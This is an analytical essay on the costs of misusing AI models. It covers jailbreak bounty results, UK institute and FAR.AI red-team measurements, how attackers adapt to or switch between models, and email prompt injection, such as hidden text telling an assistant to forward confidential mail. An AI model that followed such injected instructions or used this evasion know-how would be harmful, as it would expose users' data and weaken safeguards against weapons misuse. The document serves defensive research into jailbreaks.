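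Referral to the authorities is a penalty that no reseller can take on for a customer, as long as the company can identify the person and the police can reach them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that the company shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. A company can sometimes identify people without seeing a passport. Anthropic says it traced some of the February traffic to individual researchers at DeepSeek from the technical details of their requests. But it published those findings, and the accusations against Moonshot, in February, and according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026), it then attributed more than 23 million further exchanges to Moonshot between May and July. Public exposure evidently did not stop a company in another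 country, though it might well frighten an individual within reach of the FBI.

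## How many real attackers adapt to a detector?

The cost formulas describe an attacker who keeps trying. Many attackers stop at the first refusal, and supporters of imperfect detectors say that most do. Part of their argument comes from security economics, where researchers have asked why most computer users escape harm even though many would be easy to attack.

### Why most possible attacks never happen

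Herley (2016) points out in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that most people can't be facing an attacker who will try everything. If two billion people are online and two million of them are criminals, there are a thousand users for every criminal. Most users avoid being robbed even though most neglect their security. Against an attacker who does try everything, a defence with one hole is as bad as none, and security engineers often plan for that case.

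Herley's explanation is that an attacker who wants money will attack only if E{G} − C > 0, where E{G} is the average gain over all attacks, including failures, and C is the average cost, including the cost of finding a victim and turning access into cash. Getting the cash is often the hard part. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers when they discover them, so a thief with a stolen password also needs a "money mule", who accepts the transfer and sends the money on in a form the bank can't recall. Each mule can be used only once or twice, so thieves run out of mules before they run out of passwords.

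An attack is scalable if its total cost barely rises as the attacker adds victims. Phishing, in which criminals imitate a trusted company to steal passwords, is scalable when they send the same email to millions of people. An attack that needs work on each victim isn't scalable, so the attacker has to choose victims well. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one success in 20 to make a profit, they have to find a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among the worthwhile victims as among everyone else. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) gives the example of a bank customer whose password is their dog's name. Knowing the name would open an occasional account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

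A weak detector can therefore help a lot if it adds work to every attack. If a spam filter forces a spammer to rewrite each message by hand, the spammer may go out of business even though every rewritten message gets through. Herley recommends looking for defences that make scalable attacks non-scalable in this way, and mentions a small charge per email as one proposal.

Only part of this applies to chatbots. Herley's potential victims are safe largely because there are so many of them, whereas someone who wants an AI model's help has only a few highly capable models to choose from. Herley also limits the argument to attackers who want money, so it may predict what a fraudster will do, but it is little help in predicting the behavior of people who want to kill, like the bioterrorists in Greenblatt's example, or people who break safeguards for fun.

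### Crude changes that work

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that studies of invisible changes to pictures mostly didn't match any real attacker's problem. They asked what different attackers have to preserve. Someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match only has to keep the fight watchable, because viewers want the stream to survive and will put up with obvious changes. Streamers therefore crop the video or film a television screen to get past copyright-detection software. Someone who posts intimate pictures to harass a person needs the victim to stay recognisable, and the author of a malicious program only needs it to keep working.

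None of these attackers has to calculate gradients, which measure how each pixel affects a classifier's output and which most white-box attacks need. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) found no case of a real attacker using them in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI. Apruzzese and colleagues also studied data from a commercial detector of phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 pages, which experts had to check by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small sample of the rest, Apruzzese and colleagues found deliberate tricks that had been known for decades. Eykholt and colleagues list blurring, cropping and misspelling among them.

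These results show that attackers use simple methods, but attackers can adapt with simple methods too. A criminal who blurs a company's logo has probably guessed that software checks for it. The argument for weak detectors depends on how many attackers change their approach after a detector stops them, and the phishing data don't show that.

Simple methods can also be enough. In a 2021 contest that Apruzzese and colleagues studied, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector using as few queries as possible, without seeing inside it. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners were the last to submit their solution and the third-placed team the first, so the winning attack probably took more time. Academic work largely ignores the time attacks take. Among 88 papers on attacking or defending machine-learning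 systems that appeared at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, Apruzzese and colleagues found three that gave a cost in dollars and none that counted people's time.

Contestants are volunteers, so the contest doesn't show how many criminals would make the same effort. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied phishing messages that recipients at five companies spotted and reported over ten months. Every message had got past all the companies' security layers. The researchers say sophisticated evasion is becoming more common in phishing. That fits Herley's condition, because a phisher who finds a way past the filters can use it on many victims.

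Attackers also adapt more easily when they can see what the defence is doing. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers. The first layers are meant to block attacks at scale, including attempts to probe the system with many queries, and few posts reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The verdict combines several layers and comes after a delay, so spammers may not know which of their actions caused it, or even that a detector was involved. Apruzzese and colleagues say that only a small portion of malicious activity gets through, and only with huge effort. One of them worked for Meta, which owns Facebook.

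Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that a defence is worth having even if it works only against attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. Later researchers have repeated the finding about gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), for example, uses it to argue against expensive protection for software that detects network intrusions. But it adds no new evidence about attackers, because it cites Apruzzese and colleagues' search.

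### Attackers missing from the records

The 9,000 phishing pages were the ones the detector was unsure about. If a page had fooled it completely, the detector would have scored the page as harmless and nobody would have checked it, so the sample leaves out the most successful attackers. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) cites what seem to be the same pages as evidence that real attackers are turning to adversarial techniques, though these rely on knowledge of phishing instead of algorithms. It also mentions a 2022 survey in which only 28.7% of machine-learning practitioners reported knowing about adversarial machine learning. People who don't know about an attack are unlikely to record it. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that some real attackers may be computing gradients, "but we cannot prove it (yet)".

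Published cases have a different bias, toward attacks by security researchers. Eykholt and colleagues reviewed four cases from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and researchers had carried out three of them. In the fourth, two criminals used photographs and a deepfake app in 2018 to pass a Chinese facial-recognition check and issue fake tax invoices. They seem to have been able to retry as often as they liked without penalty.

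AI companies' reports on misuse have the same gap as the phishing data. When Anthropic counted the fraudulent accounts it linked to DeepSeek or Alibaba, it could count only the accounts it had found. Suppose 1,000 people misuse a hypothetical company's chatbot. 900 of them copy old jailbreaks, and the company catches half of these. The other 100 adapt to its defences, and it catches 2% of them. The company closes 452 accounts, of which two belong to adaptive attackers. In its report, about one attacker in 200 would be adaptive, when the true figure is one in ten.

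The company could correct the figure if it knew both catch rates. It would divide the number of attackers caught in each group by that group's catch rate. Catching 2 adaptive attackers at a rate of 2% implies 100 in total, and catching 450 others at 50% implies 900, so one attacker in ten is adaptive. The company can't learn the catch rate for adaptive attackers from its own records, because the attackers it missed aren't in them. It could estimate the rate by hiring skilled testers to misuse the system and counting how many the detector catches, although the testers may differ from real attackers.

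Evidence from outside the companies avoids part of this problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, cite reports that Boko Haram, a Nigerian terrorist group, trains its members to use jailbreaks so that AI models will help them fix weapons, design explosives and plan attacks. They also say that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. These cases show that some dangerous people try to get around a chatbot's refusals, but not how common such attackers are.

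The share of attackers who adapt may also matter less than the share of harm they cause. If each of the 100 adaptive attackers in the example caused 20 times as much harm as each of the other 900, they would cause 69% of the total. A detector that stopped all of the other 900 and none of the adaptive attackers would stop 90% of attackers but prevent only 31% of the harm.

### Copied jailbreaks and quick fixes

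An unskilled attacker doesn't need to adapt if someone else has already done so and published the result. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that many people who find jailbreaks post them on the social network X. Research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. Copying makes jailbreaking scalable in Herley's sense, because any number of people can use the result of one search.

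Herley notes that scalable attacks are also easy to see, which alerts defenders. Once a jailbreak is public, the company can read it too. Gilmer and colleagues point out that if attackers commit to a method without adapting it to the defender's model, their inputs follow a fixed pattern, so the defender can collect examples and train a detector on them. The person who found the jailbreak can then look for another, but the people who copied it are left with one the detector recognises. Using it may even give them away, since an honest user has little reason to type a jailbreak.

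The harm from copying therefore depends on how fast companies respond. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Google has said that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right because, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, neither the public nor policymakers can see how quickly companies respond. They want an independent body to collect reports and publish how long each developer takes to respond.

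Gleave and Barton-Cooper's experience suggests that responses to reported jailbreaks vary. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed the company now called SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers. He and Barton-Cooper say that companies listen to FAR.AI but dispute how serious its findings are and decide for themselves when to update their safeguards. Both are arguing for better reporting channels, so they have reason to stress the failures. At the other extreme, they report that the US government shut down access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a few days after its launch, after someone allegedly found a narrow jailbreak for cyberattacks.

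Suppose new public jailbreaks appear at random times, at an average rate of λ a day, and each works for L days before the company fixes it. The chance that no public jailbreak works on a given day is then e^(−λL), which falls exponentially as fixes take longer.

| New public jailbreaks per month | Days until each is fixed | Share of days with none working |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 90% |
| 1 | 30 | 37% |
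| 10 | 3 | 37% |
| 100 | 3 | under 0.01% |

In the first row, someone who relies on copied jailbreaks usually finds that none of them work. In the last row, the company fixes each jailbreak just as quickly, but another is almost always available. If some models really have hundreds of universal jailbreaks, a company won't keep up by fixing them one at a time. It needs fixes that also stop related jailbreaks nobody has published yet.

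Jailbreaks that circulate privately are harder to deal with. A group can teach a technique to its members, as Boko Haram reportedly does, without posting it where the company could see it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also relay Anthropic's warning that people who find jailbreaks may sell them on the black market if they have no well-paid legal way to report them. Buyers have a reason to keep the technique secret, so the company would have to discover it from their conversations with the model. Its best chance may be a monitor that judges the model's answers, since those have to contain the harmful information however the buyers disguise their requests.

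### Where refused attackers go

A refused attacker may also switch to a less guarded model, or to an open-weight model that no operator monitors. Apruzzese and colleagues expect real attackers to use the fewest resources needed to reach their objective. The detector's effect on total harm depends on how many refused attackers switch and how much the other model helps them.

Suppose the detector turns away a share r of attackers, who would all have done equal harm. A share s of those turned away switch to another model and do a fraction h of the harm they would have done with the first. The detector then reduces total harm by a fraction r(1 − sh). With r = 80%, s = 75% and h = 40%, harm falls by 56%. If the other model is just as useful to attackers (h = 1), harm falls by only 20%. If every attacker turned away also switches (s = 1), harm doesn't fall at all.

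So the detector is close to pointless against misuse that a freely available model can support equally well, which probably includes writing a convincing scam email. It is much more useful when the task needs abilities that only the guarded models have. The benchmark of covert misuse described earlier deliberately uses questions that weaker open-weight models can't answer, so h is close to zero for them. As open-weight models improve, h rises, so a detector that prevents a lot of harm this year may prevent little of it later, even if it detects attacks just as well, though it will have delayed the attackers in the meantime.

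Attackers can also move between guarded models. If one company's safeguards take far less money and time to beat than its rivals', attackers who know this will go there first, and stronger detectors elsewhere will mostly shift misuse from one model to another. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's finding concerned two of the four models tested, and if the other two were much harder to break, an attacker would have had good reason to switch. Each company could truthfully report less misuse of its own model while the total barely changed. If developers shared jailbreaks and fixes with one another, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave recommend, the gaps between their safeguards might narrow.

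While attackers use a company's model, the company can review their conversations and report the attackers to the police, but it can't see what they do after they switch to a model on their own computer. This is another reason to block dangerous answers immediately but delay the ban, as long as the detector catches those answers reliably.

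## How much have input classifiers raised the cost of jailbreaking AI systems?

The best-defended chatbots have become much harder to jailbreak since 2024. Testers who once needed minutes may now need hours or days, at least for questions about biological weapons, but skilled testers still eventually succeed. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) reports that Apostol Vassilev of NIST has proved that some prompt can defeat any finite set of safeguards. The proof doesn't show how to find that prompt or estimate how much effort the search would take. Vassilev wants defenders to make the search require more resources than attackers have.

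Three groups have tried to measure how much effort or money jailbreaking takes. Anthropic counted its testers' hours and queries, the UK's AI Security Institute counted its experts' hours, and FAR.AI counted the dollars it spent on queries.

### Anthropic's first classifiers

Sharma and colleagues made their two classifiers by fine-tuning existing language models, or training them further on a narrower task. They translated and paraphrased the sample conversations generated from their rules, so that the training data would include the same request in many forms. They also had a language model invent new attacks from descriptions of known ones, and added harmless queries to reduce false positives. The output classifier receives only the answer, so they trained the input classifier to flag prompts that ask the main model to disguise what it writes.

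The output classifier has to judge unfinished text. In training, it learns only whether the whole answer was harmful, and it has to predict this after every token. If z_t is its raw score after t tokens, and σ converts a score into a probability, the prediction is

p_t = (1 − ω) × σ(z_t) + ω × (the highest σ(z) so far),

where ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. Early on, the classifier learns from each token separately. Later it learns from its highest estimate so far, which is closer to how the system works in use, because one high score stops the answer.

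Sharma and colleagues tested the system by paying people to break it. They received 800 applications through HackerOne, a company that runs bug-bounty programmes, and invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively took part. Participants tried to get the system to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak, depending on how many questions it answered. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards gave. Participants knew the system's design, and for most of the programme they could resubmit after learning which answers had counted, which is more help than a real attacker would get. Anthropic estimated the total effort at about 4,700 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,200 to 7,400, and paid out $95,000.

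None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required about as much detail as the unguarded model gave, the best participant answered six of the ten questions across all of that participant's reports. They used that 60% in a rough model of a weapons project with many steps. If each step has an independent 60% chance of a detailed answer, the chance of getting detailed answers for all the steps of a ten-step project is about 0.6%.

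The independence assumption overstates the strength of the defence if attackers cooperate. At the half-detail standard, four reports answered even the hardest question, and more than 30 answered the easiest. Together, the participants had answers to all ten questions, although no one person did. Sharma and colleagues think that many of these answers were less useful than their scores suggest, because the best attacks mostly exploited the automated grading. One report did seem to contain a universal jailbreak, but it relied on a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had been triggered.

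A more serious limitation is that this prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. That rate is too high for a commercial chatbot, so the result shows how well a very strict system can resist jailbreaks.

Sharma and colleagues also measured what each part of the system contributed by replaying a random tenth of the testers' prompts against different versions. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% against the ordinary model, which was trained to refuse. Adding the input classifier cut the ordinary model's rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. But the testers had written these prompts to beat both classifiers together. An attacker who could concentrate on the input classifier alone would probably have succeeded more than 2% of the time.

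They then built a milder version, based on a smaller model and trained on rules about chemical weapons. They tested it with 5,681 automated jailbreak attempts using methods left out of its training. Counting any attempt that wasn't refused as a success, a single attempt succeeded 86% of the time against the ordinary model and under 5% of the time against the guarded one. On 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, though the increase was larger for questions about chemistry. They also increased the computation needed to produce answers by 23.7%. No human tester tried to break this version, so the thousands of hours of testing provide little direct evidence about it.

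### A cheaper successor

Cunningham and colleagues reported in January 2026 that further testing had exposed two kinds of attack that beat the older design. Both made the model perform worse. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2%, but it scored 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. That loss makes the attacks less useful to someone who needs correct instructions, but Cunningham and colleagues expected that people could find attacks that reduce performance less.

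The new system, which checks each answer in light of the question, relies on the linear probe to limit computation. In an example using Google's open-weight Gemma models, a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, whereas a separate classifier the size of the 4-billion-parameter version needs about 8 billion. When the probe flags an exchange, the system bases its decision on a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and a second classifier's score (45%). On jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores agreed less closely with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Stacked detectors need this kind of difference, and the combination let through fewer attacks than either part alone.

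To compare systems that had received different amounts of testing, they counted "high-risk vulnerabilities" per thousand queries sent by testers. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets at least half-detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The table shows the results for four systems. The hours are how long testers said they took to find an attack. In the first two rows, the hours cover only attacks that got answers to all eight questions.

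| System | Testers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Average hours to find | Computing cost | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 27 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 100 (one attack) | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 33 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
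| Production system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 30 (one attack) | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is the fall in computation. If the older classifiers added about 24% to the computation needed to run the model, as in the 2025 paper, the new ones would add less than 1%. The refusal rate fell by about a third in Cunningham and colleagues' own measurements, from 0.073% of traffic with the older design to 0.05% with the new one. They also compare the new rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, which makes the improvement look larger.

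The gain in robustness is less certain. The production system's vulnerability rate is 3.7 times lower than the older design's, but that figure is based on only one vulnerability. If the production system were no better than the older design, testers sending 198,000 queries would find about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and would find one or none about 12% of the time. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems combined. Testers found eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the older design's rate, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 20. By the last two tests, Anthropic had also changed half the questions and raised the top bounty to $35,000, so the results are not fully comparable.

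Self-reported hours hardly changed between the first row and the last, although the two figures cover different kinds of attack. No participant in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that got the two-stage system in the third row to answer all eight questions, but expert testers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

Anthropic was testing its own product, but the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on tests of more than 30 AI systems from many developers. The Institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert tester took ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the first and more than seven hours for the second, about 40 times as long.

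The comparison rests on two systems, which the Institute doesn't name. Input classifiers alone don't explain the increase. The Institute links the progress to several changes, including better safety training, real-time monitoring like Anthropic's, and companies' efforts to find and fix universal jailbreaks quickly. Part of the 40-fold gap also comes from a difference between the tests, because the expert in the first found and applied a vulnerability that was already public, while the expert in the second had to develop a new attack.

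Testers at the Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested. These attacks extracted forbidden information about as accurately as a similar model without safeguards would give it, so skilled attackers can mostly avoid the damage that Cunningham and colleagues saw on science questions. The Institute expects a novice would take far longer than seven hours to develop such an attack.

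Some recent systems could still be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks, and a model could be much easier to break on other subjects than on biological misuse. More capable models were not reliably safer. In a public competition, general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. The Institute concluded that robustness depended mostly on how much effort a company put into its defences.

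The UK AI Security Institute has since reported an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. This February 2026 attack triggered many flags along the way. If such tools spread, expert hours will become a poorer guide to what an attack requires, because a program can do some of the work.

### FAR.AI's price for a jailbreak

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) measures the cost of jailbreaking in dollars. It tests four companies' flagship models as of July 2026: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. Its toolkit combines 67 known components into 1,500 attacks. A program chose 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500.

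Timm and colleagues tried the attacks on 360 forbidden requests, divided equally among five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. They first tried each attack on eight requests in a subject. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 new ones, and if it worked on at least half of those, they tried it on all 72 requests in that subject. They called an attack a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72, so an attack could count as universal even if it failed in the other four subjects.

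The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert's combinations added 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini. Neither search found any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably a little low. The automated graders missed about 24% of the successes that human reviewers identified, and counted about 2% of the failures as successes.

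Timm and colleagues calculated their headline prices by dividing what the random search spent on each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. This gave about $58 per jailbreak for Grok and $278 for Gemini, so the searches cost roughly $3,700 and $5,000 in total.

An attacker who needs one jailbreak won't necessarily pay the average, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for someone who tests attacks one at a time and stops at the first that works. It is approximately

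price per query × queries per attack tested × number of attacks tested before one succeeds.

Timm and colleagues imagine an attacker who tries each attack on eight requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. Confirming a promising attack takes 103 queries in all, enough to distinguish one that works 85% of the time from one that works 75%, with a 5% risk of accepting the weaker attack and a 20% risk of rejecting the stronger. If one attack in 20 survived the first screen, the attacker would send about 13 queries per attack on average instead of 103. Timm and colleagues also raise the estimate when the successful attacks are near-copies of one another, since ten versions of one idea are harder to find by chance than ten separate ideas.

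By this method, a universal jailbreak outside biology cost between $102 and $206 for Grok and between $307 and $581 for Gemini. An attacker who skipped the first screen would pay $719 to $954 for Grok and about $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini. The models ranked in the same order whichever method Timm and colleagues used, but the order of the subjects changed. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's post about the results, gives Grok's weakest subject as cyber, at $24. By this method, cyber is Grok's most expensive subject apart from biology, at $206. The dollar figures are therefore more useful for ranking models than for estimating what an attack would cost.

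FAR.AI's figure of $14,200 for the two strongest models is a lower limit. The formula divides by the number of successes, and the search found none, so Timm and colleagues used three, the largest plausible number. A search that would find three on average would still find none about 5% of the time, so they are 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend more than $14,200, if a universal jailbreak exists at all. The same figure appears for every model and subject where the search found nothing, including Grok and Gemini on biology. It mostly reflects the size of the search, so it can't show whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is stronger.

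*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* calls all these numbers optimistic because they assume a low-effort attacker. Experts can learn from what works, and combinations chosen by an expert succeeded far more often than random ones. Timm and colleagues also left out all methods that adjust an attack based on the target's answers, because such searches cost too much to run across thousands of combinations. They acknowledge that these methods can be especially effective against the strongest models. As with the detectors that Nasr and colleagues re-tested, surviving a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence that a system can withstand an adaptive attacker.

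МирТесен's *Британский институт безопасности выявил серьёзные уязвимости в модели OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol*, a second-hand account in Russian, says that the UK Institute found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol that let the model find and exploit weaknesses in other people's code. If that is right, the Institute's experts broke a model that withstood 1,500 fixed attacks. A narrow jailbreak, such as the one that allegedly led the US government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5, also wouldn't count in FAR.AI's search.

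In other respects the prices are too low. They cover the fees for sending queries but not the work of building FAR.AI's toolkit, test questions and automatic graders, which took a team of specialists. FAR.AI also did not check whether the answers were accurate, and a non-expert attacker would struggle to check them.

### Where the screening is

FAR.AI's results give a rough clue about input classifiers in particular. Timm and colleagues sent the same requests without a jailbreak and recorded how often each company's system rejected them before the model began to answer. All four systems rejected 81% to 100% of the biology requests at this stage. Biology is also the only subject where FAR.AI's cost estimates exceed $14,200 for all four models. Grok and Gemini rejected none of the cyber or explosives requests at this stage, and universal jailbreaks for both models were cheap in those subjects.

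The pattern has exceptions. Grok rejected 39% of plain requests about chemical weapons, yet its estimated price there was only $102. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected almost none of them at this stage and still resisted every attack, so its other safeguards must have stopped the attacks. Rejecting a plain request is also much easier than rejecting a disguised one. But the results fit the Institute's finding that companies have protected biology far better than other subjects. The expert's combinations produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5, while defenses in the other four subjects stayed about as weak or got weaker.

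### What hours, queries and dollars count

The measures in the table below disagree partly because they count different people's effort.

| Measure | Weaker system | Stronger system | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert hours (UK AI Security Institute) | 10 minutes | over 7 hours | A skilled tester's working time | Computing and accounts |
| Hours to find (Cunningham and colleagues) | 27 | 30 | Time reported by testers who succeeded | Time spent by everyone who failed |
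| Queries per serious vulnerability (Cunningham and colleagues) | 53,000 | 198,000 | All testers' attempts, including failures | Skill, and time spent thinking |
| Dollars (Timm and colleagues) | $58 | over $14,200 | Fees for queries | Labour, tools and accounts |

The hours a jailbreak takes reflect the attacker's skill, which most would-be attackers lack. But the average for successful testers leaves out everyone who gave up. Participants spent about 1,736 hours on Anthropic's production system, and the one person who found a serious vulnerability reported spending 30 hours. Even if Anthropic had paid its top bounty of $35,000 for that find, it would have come to more than $1,000 an hour for the finder but only about $20 an hour across everyone who tried. A criminal who could identify the right specialist in advance would need something like 30 hours of work, while one who had to recruit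 testers without knowing who was good would need something closer to 1,736.

Queries are easier to count than hours and harder to exaggerate, and they can be converted into the account costs discussed earlier. Cunningham and colleagues counted only testers whose queries the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, so the 198,000 queries behind that one vulnerability included at least 9,900 refusals. If, for illustration, one refusal in 100 led to a ban on a public service, the search would use up about 100 accounts, which would cost $200 at $2 an account or $20,000 at $200 per verified identity. At five cents each, the queries would cost $9,900. Requiring verified identities would therefore about triple the cost of the search, while $2 accounts would barely change it. A careful attacker would draw fewer refusals than testers who faced no penalty for them, so these account costs are probably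 too high.

Measuring cost in dollars allows comparisons between companies in terms a buyer or regulator can understand. However, FAR.AI's version measures the price of many cheap automated attempts and captures almost nothing about skill. A model that resists random combinations would score very well even if an expert could break it in an afternoon. If random combinations do break a model, it has a serious weakness whatever the price, because anyone with a similar toolkit could find it.

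None of the three groups penalized testers for being caught, so these figures leave out whatever bans and referrals to the police would add.

### The cost of using a jailbreak twice

Anthropic, the Institute and FAR.AI all measured the effort needed to find a working attack. Because attackers can reuse and share an attack once they find it, the effort per use depends more on how long the attack keeps working than on whether it took 30 hours or 60 to find.

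The measurements so far don't include how long a jailbreak keeps working. Researchers could measure this by giving a newly found jailbreak to testers with no special skill, letting them use it on the live system with normal monitoring, and counting the useful answers they get before the company blocks the attack or bans them. Dividing the effort spent finding the jailbreak by that number would give the effort per useful answer, which is closer to what a weapons project would need. A system that took seven hours to break and a day to repair could be safer on this measure than one that took 100 hours to break and stayed broken for months.

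Attackers can also choose which model to jailbreak. FAR.AI's prices let us estimate the lowest cost of a universal jailbreak, at least for someone with its toolkit. For chemical weapons, one costs about $102 on Grok, so the thousands of dollars needed for Claude Fable 5 deter only an attacker who needs something that Grok can't provide. For cyberattacks, the cheapest costs $206. In biology, FAR.AI's search could not find a universal jailbreak for less than $14,200 on any model tested. Stronger safeguards have raised the minimum price in biology because all four companies have them.

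## What if the attacker has no account to lose?

A ban makes an attack harder only if the attacker has an account with the company, and some attackers don't need one. In a prompt injection, the account involved belongs to the victim, whose AI system reads the hidden instructions. An attacker with a private copy of a detector eventually has to use the real system, but can first fail thousands of times on the copy without risking a ban.

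### Instructions in someone else's inbox

Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks Claude to read recent emails and draft replies to any meeting requests. One email, apparently from a supplier, has hidden white text telling Claude to forward every email containing the word "confidential" to an outside address. Closing the user's account would punish the victim, and the attacker could still email other people.

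Every page or email that an agent reads is a new attempt. Because the attacker has no account to replace, the earlier formula for the cost of a bypass simplifies to q/b, the price of one attempt divided by the bypass rate. If an email costs a hundredth of a cent to send and one in 1,000 hijacks the assistant that reads it (both invented figures), each hijacking costs the attacker ten cents. The attacker also doesn't have to try the same person twice. If 100,000 assistants read the email, 100 will be hijacked on average. In practice the results would probably be more uneven, with most wordings hijacking no assistants and an occasional one hijacking thousands.

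The attacker gets less feedback than a jailbreaker because the assistant replies to its user, not to the attacker. The attacker knows an attempt succeeded when the stolen emails arrive, but silence could mean that a detector blocked the message, that the model ignored it, or that no assistant ever read it. The result can also depend on what the user asked for. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a hostile email, disguised as a follow-up about a company restructuring, that outside researchers reported in 2025. It worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails about a new-employee process. An attacker who heard nothing back wouldn't know whether to change the wording or wait for the user to make a different request.

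Attackers can get better feedback by opening an account and emailing themselves, but then they have an account to lose, and its history fills up with hostile emails. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), expects that attackers will usually have to refine an attack. He recommends that operators log tool calls, which are a model's requests to use something like an email program, and respond to those that fail, since they may reveal an attack early.

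Failed attempts can even cost the defender more than the attacker. Software developer Simon Willison describes a public challenge in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*. Fernando Irarrázaval invited strangers to email an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 and make it leak a secret. None of the 6,000 attempts worked, but they cost $500 in computing, and Google suspended an account on the receiving end for getting too much mail. Participants averaged three attempts each, so few can have spent long refining an attack.

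### Substitutes for a ban

An operator can block the sender or the website instead. But the attacker can cheaply get a new address or domain, and blocking works badly when the hostile text is on a respectable site. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, a post from Google's Chrome security team, points out that injections can appear in user reviews and in third-party content embedded in a page. Blocking an online shop because of one review would hurt the shop and its customers.

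Tracing the text itself may work better for a company that runs assistants for many people, because it can see the same message arriving in many inboxes. If the company removes every copy once a detector flags one, a single flag can end the whole mailing, just as it could end an account. Suppose again that one copy in 1,000 hijacks an assistant and that the detector flags one copy in ten. If assistants read the copies one after another, the average number of hijackings before the first flag is b/c, or 0.01, instead of 100. The real number would be higher, since many assistants read their mail at the same time and the attacker can reword each copy. A wording that the detector never flags would still hijack all 100 assistants.

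An operator can also use the origin of a text to decide what the agent may do after reading it. David C repeats a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing information from a party should have only that party's privileges. Without anyone judging whether a stranger's email is hostile, an assistant reading it would lose access to any tool its owner wouldn't let a stranger use.

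### Is 99% a failing grade?

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison says he is "deeply suspicious" of products that claim to catch 95% of prompt injection attacks, because in web security "95% is very much a failing grade". The objection also applies to a filter that stops 99%, since an attacker who can make 300 independent attempts without penalty has a 95% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, but an attacker who will accept any victim can look for vulnerable ones.

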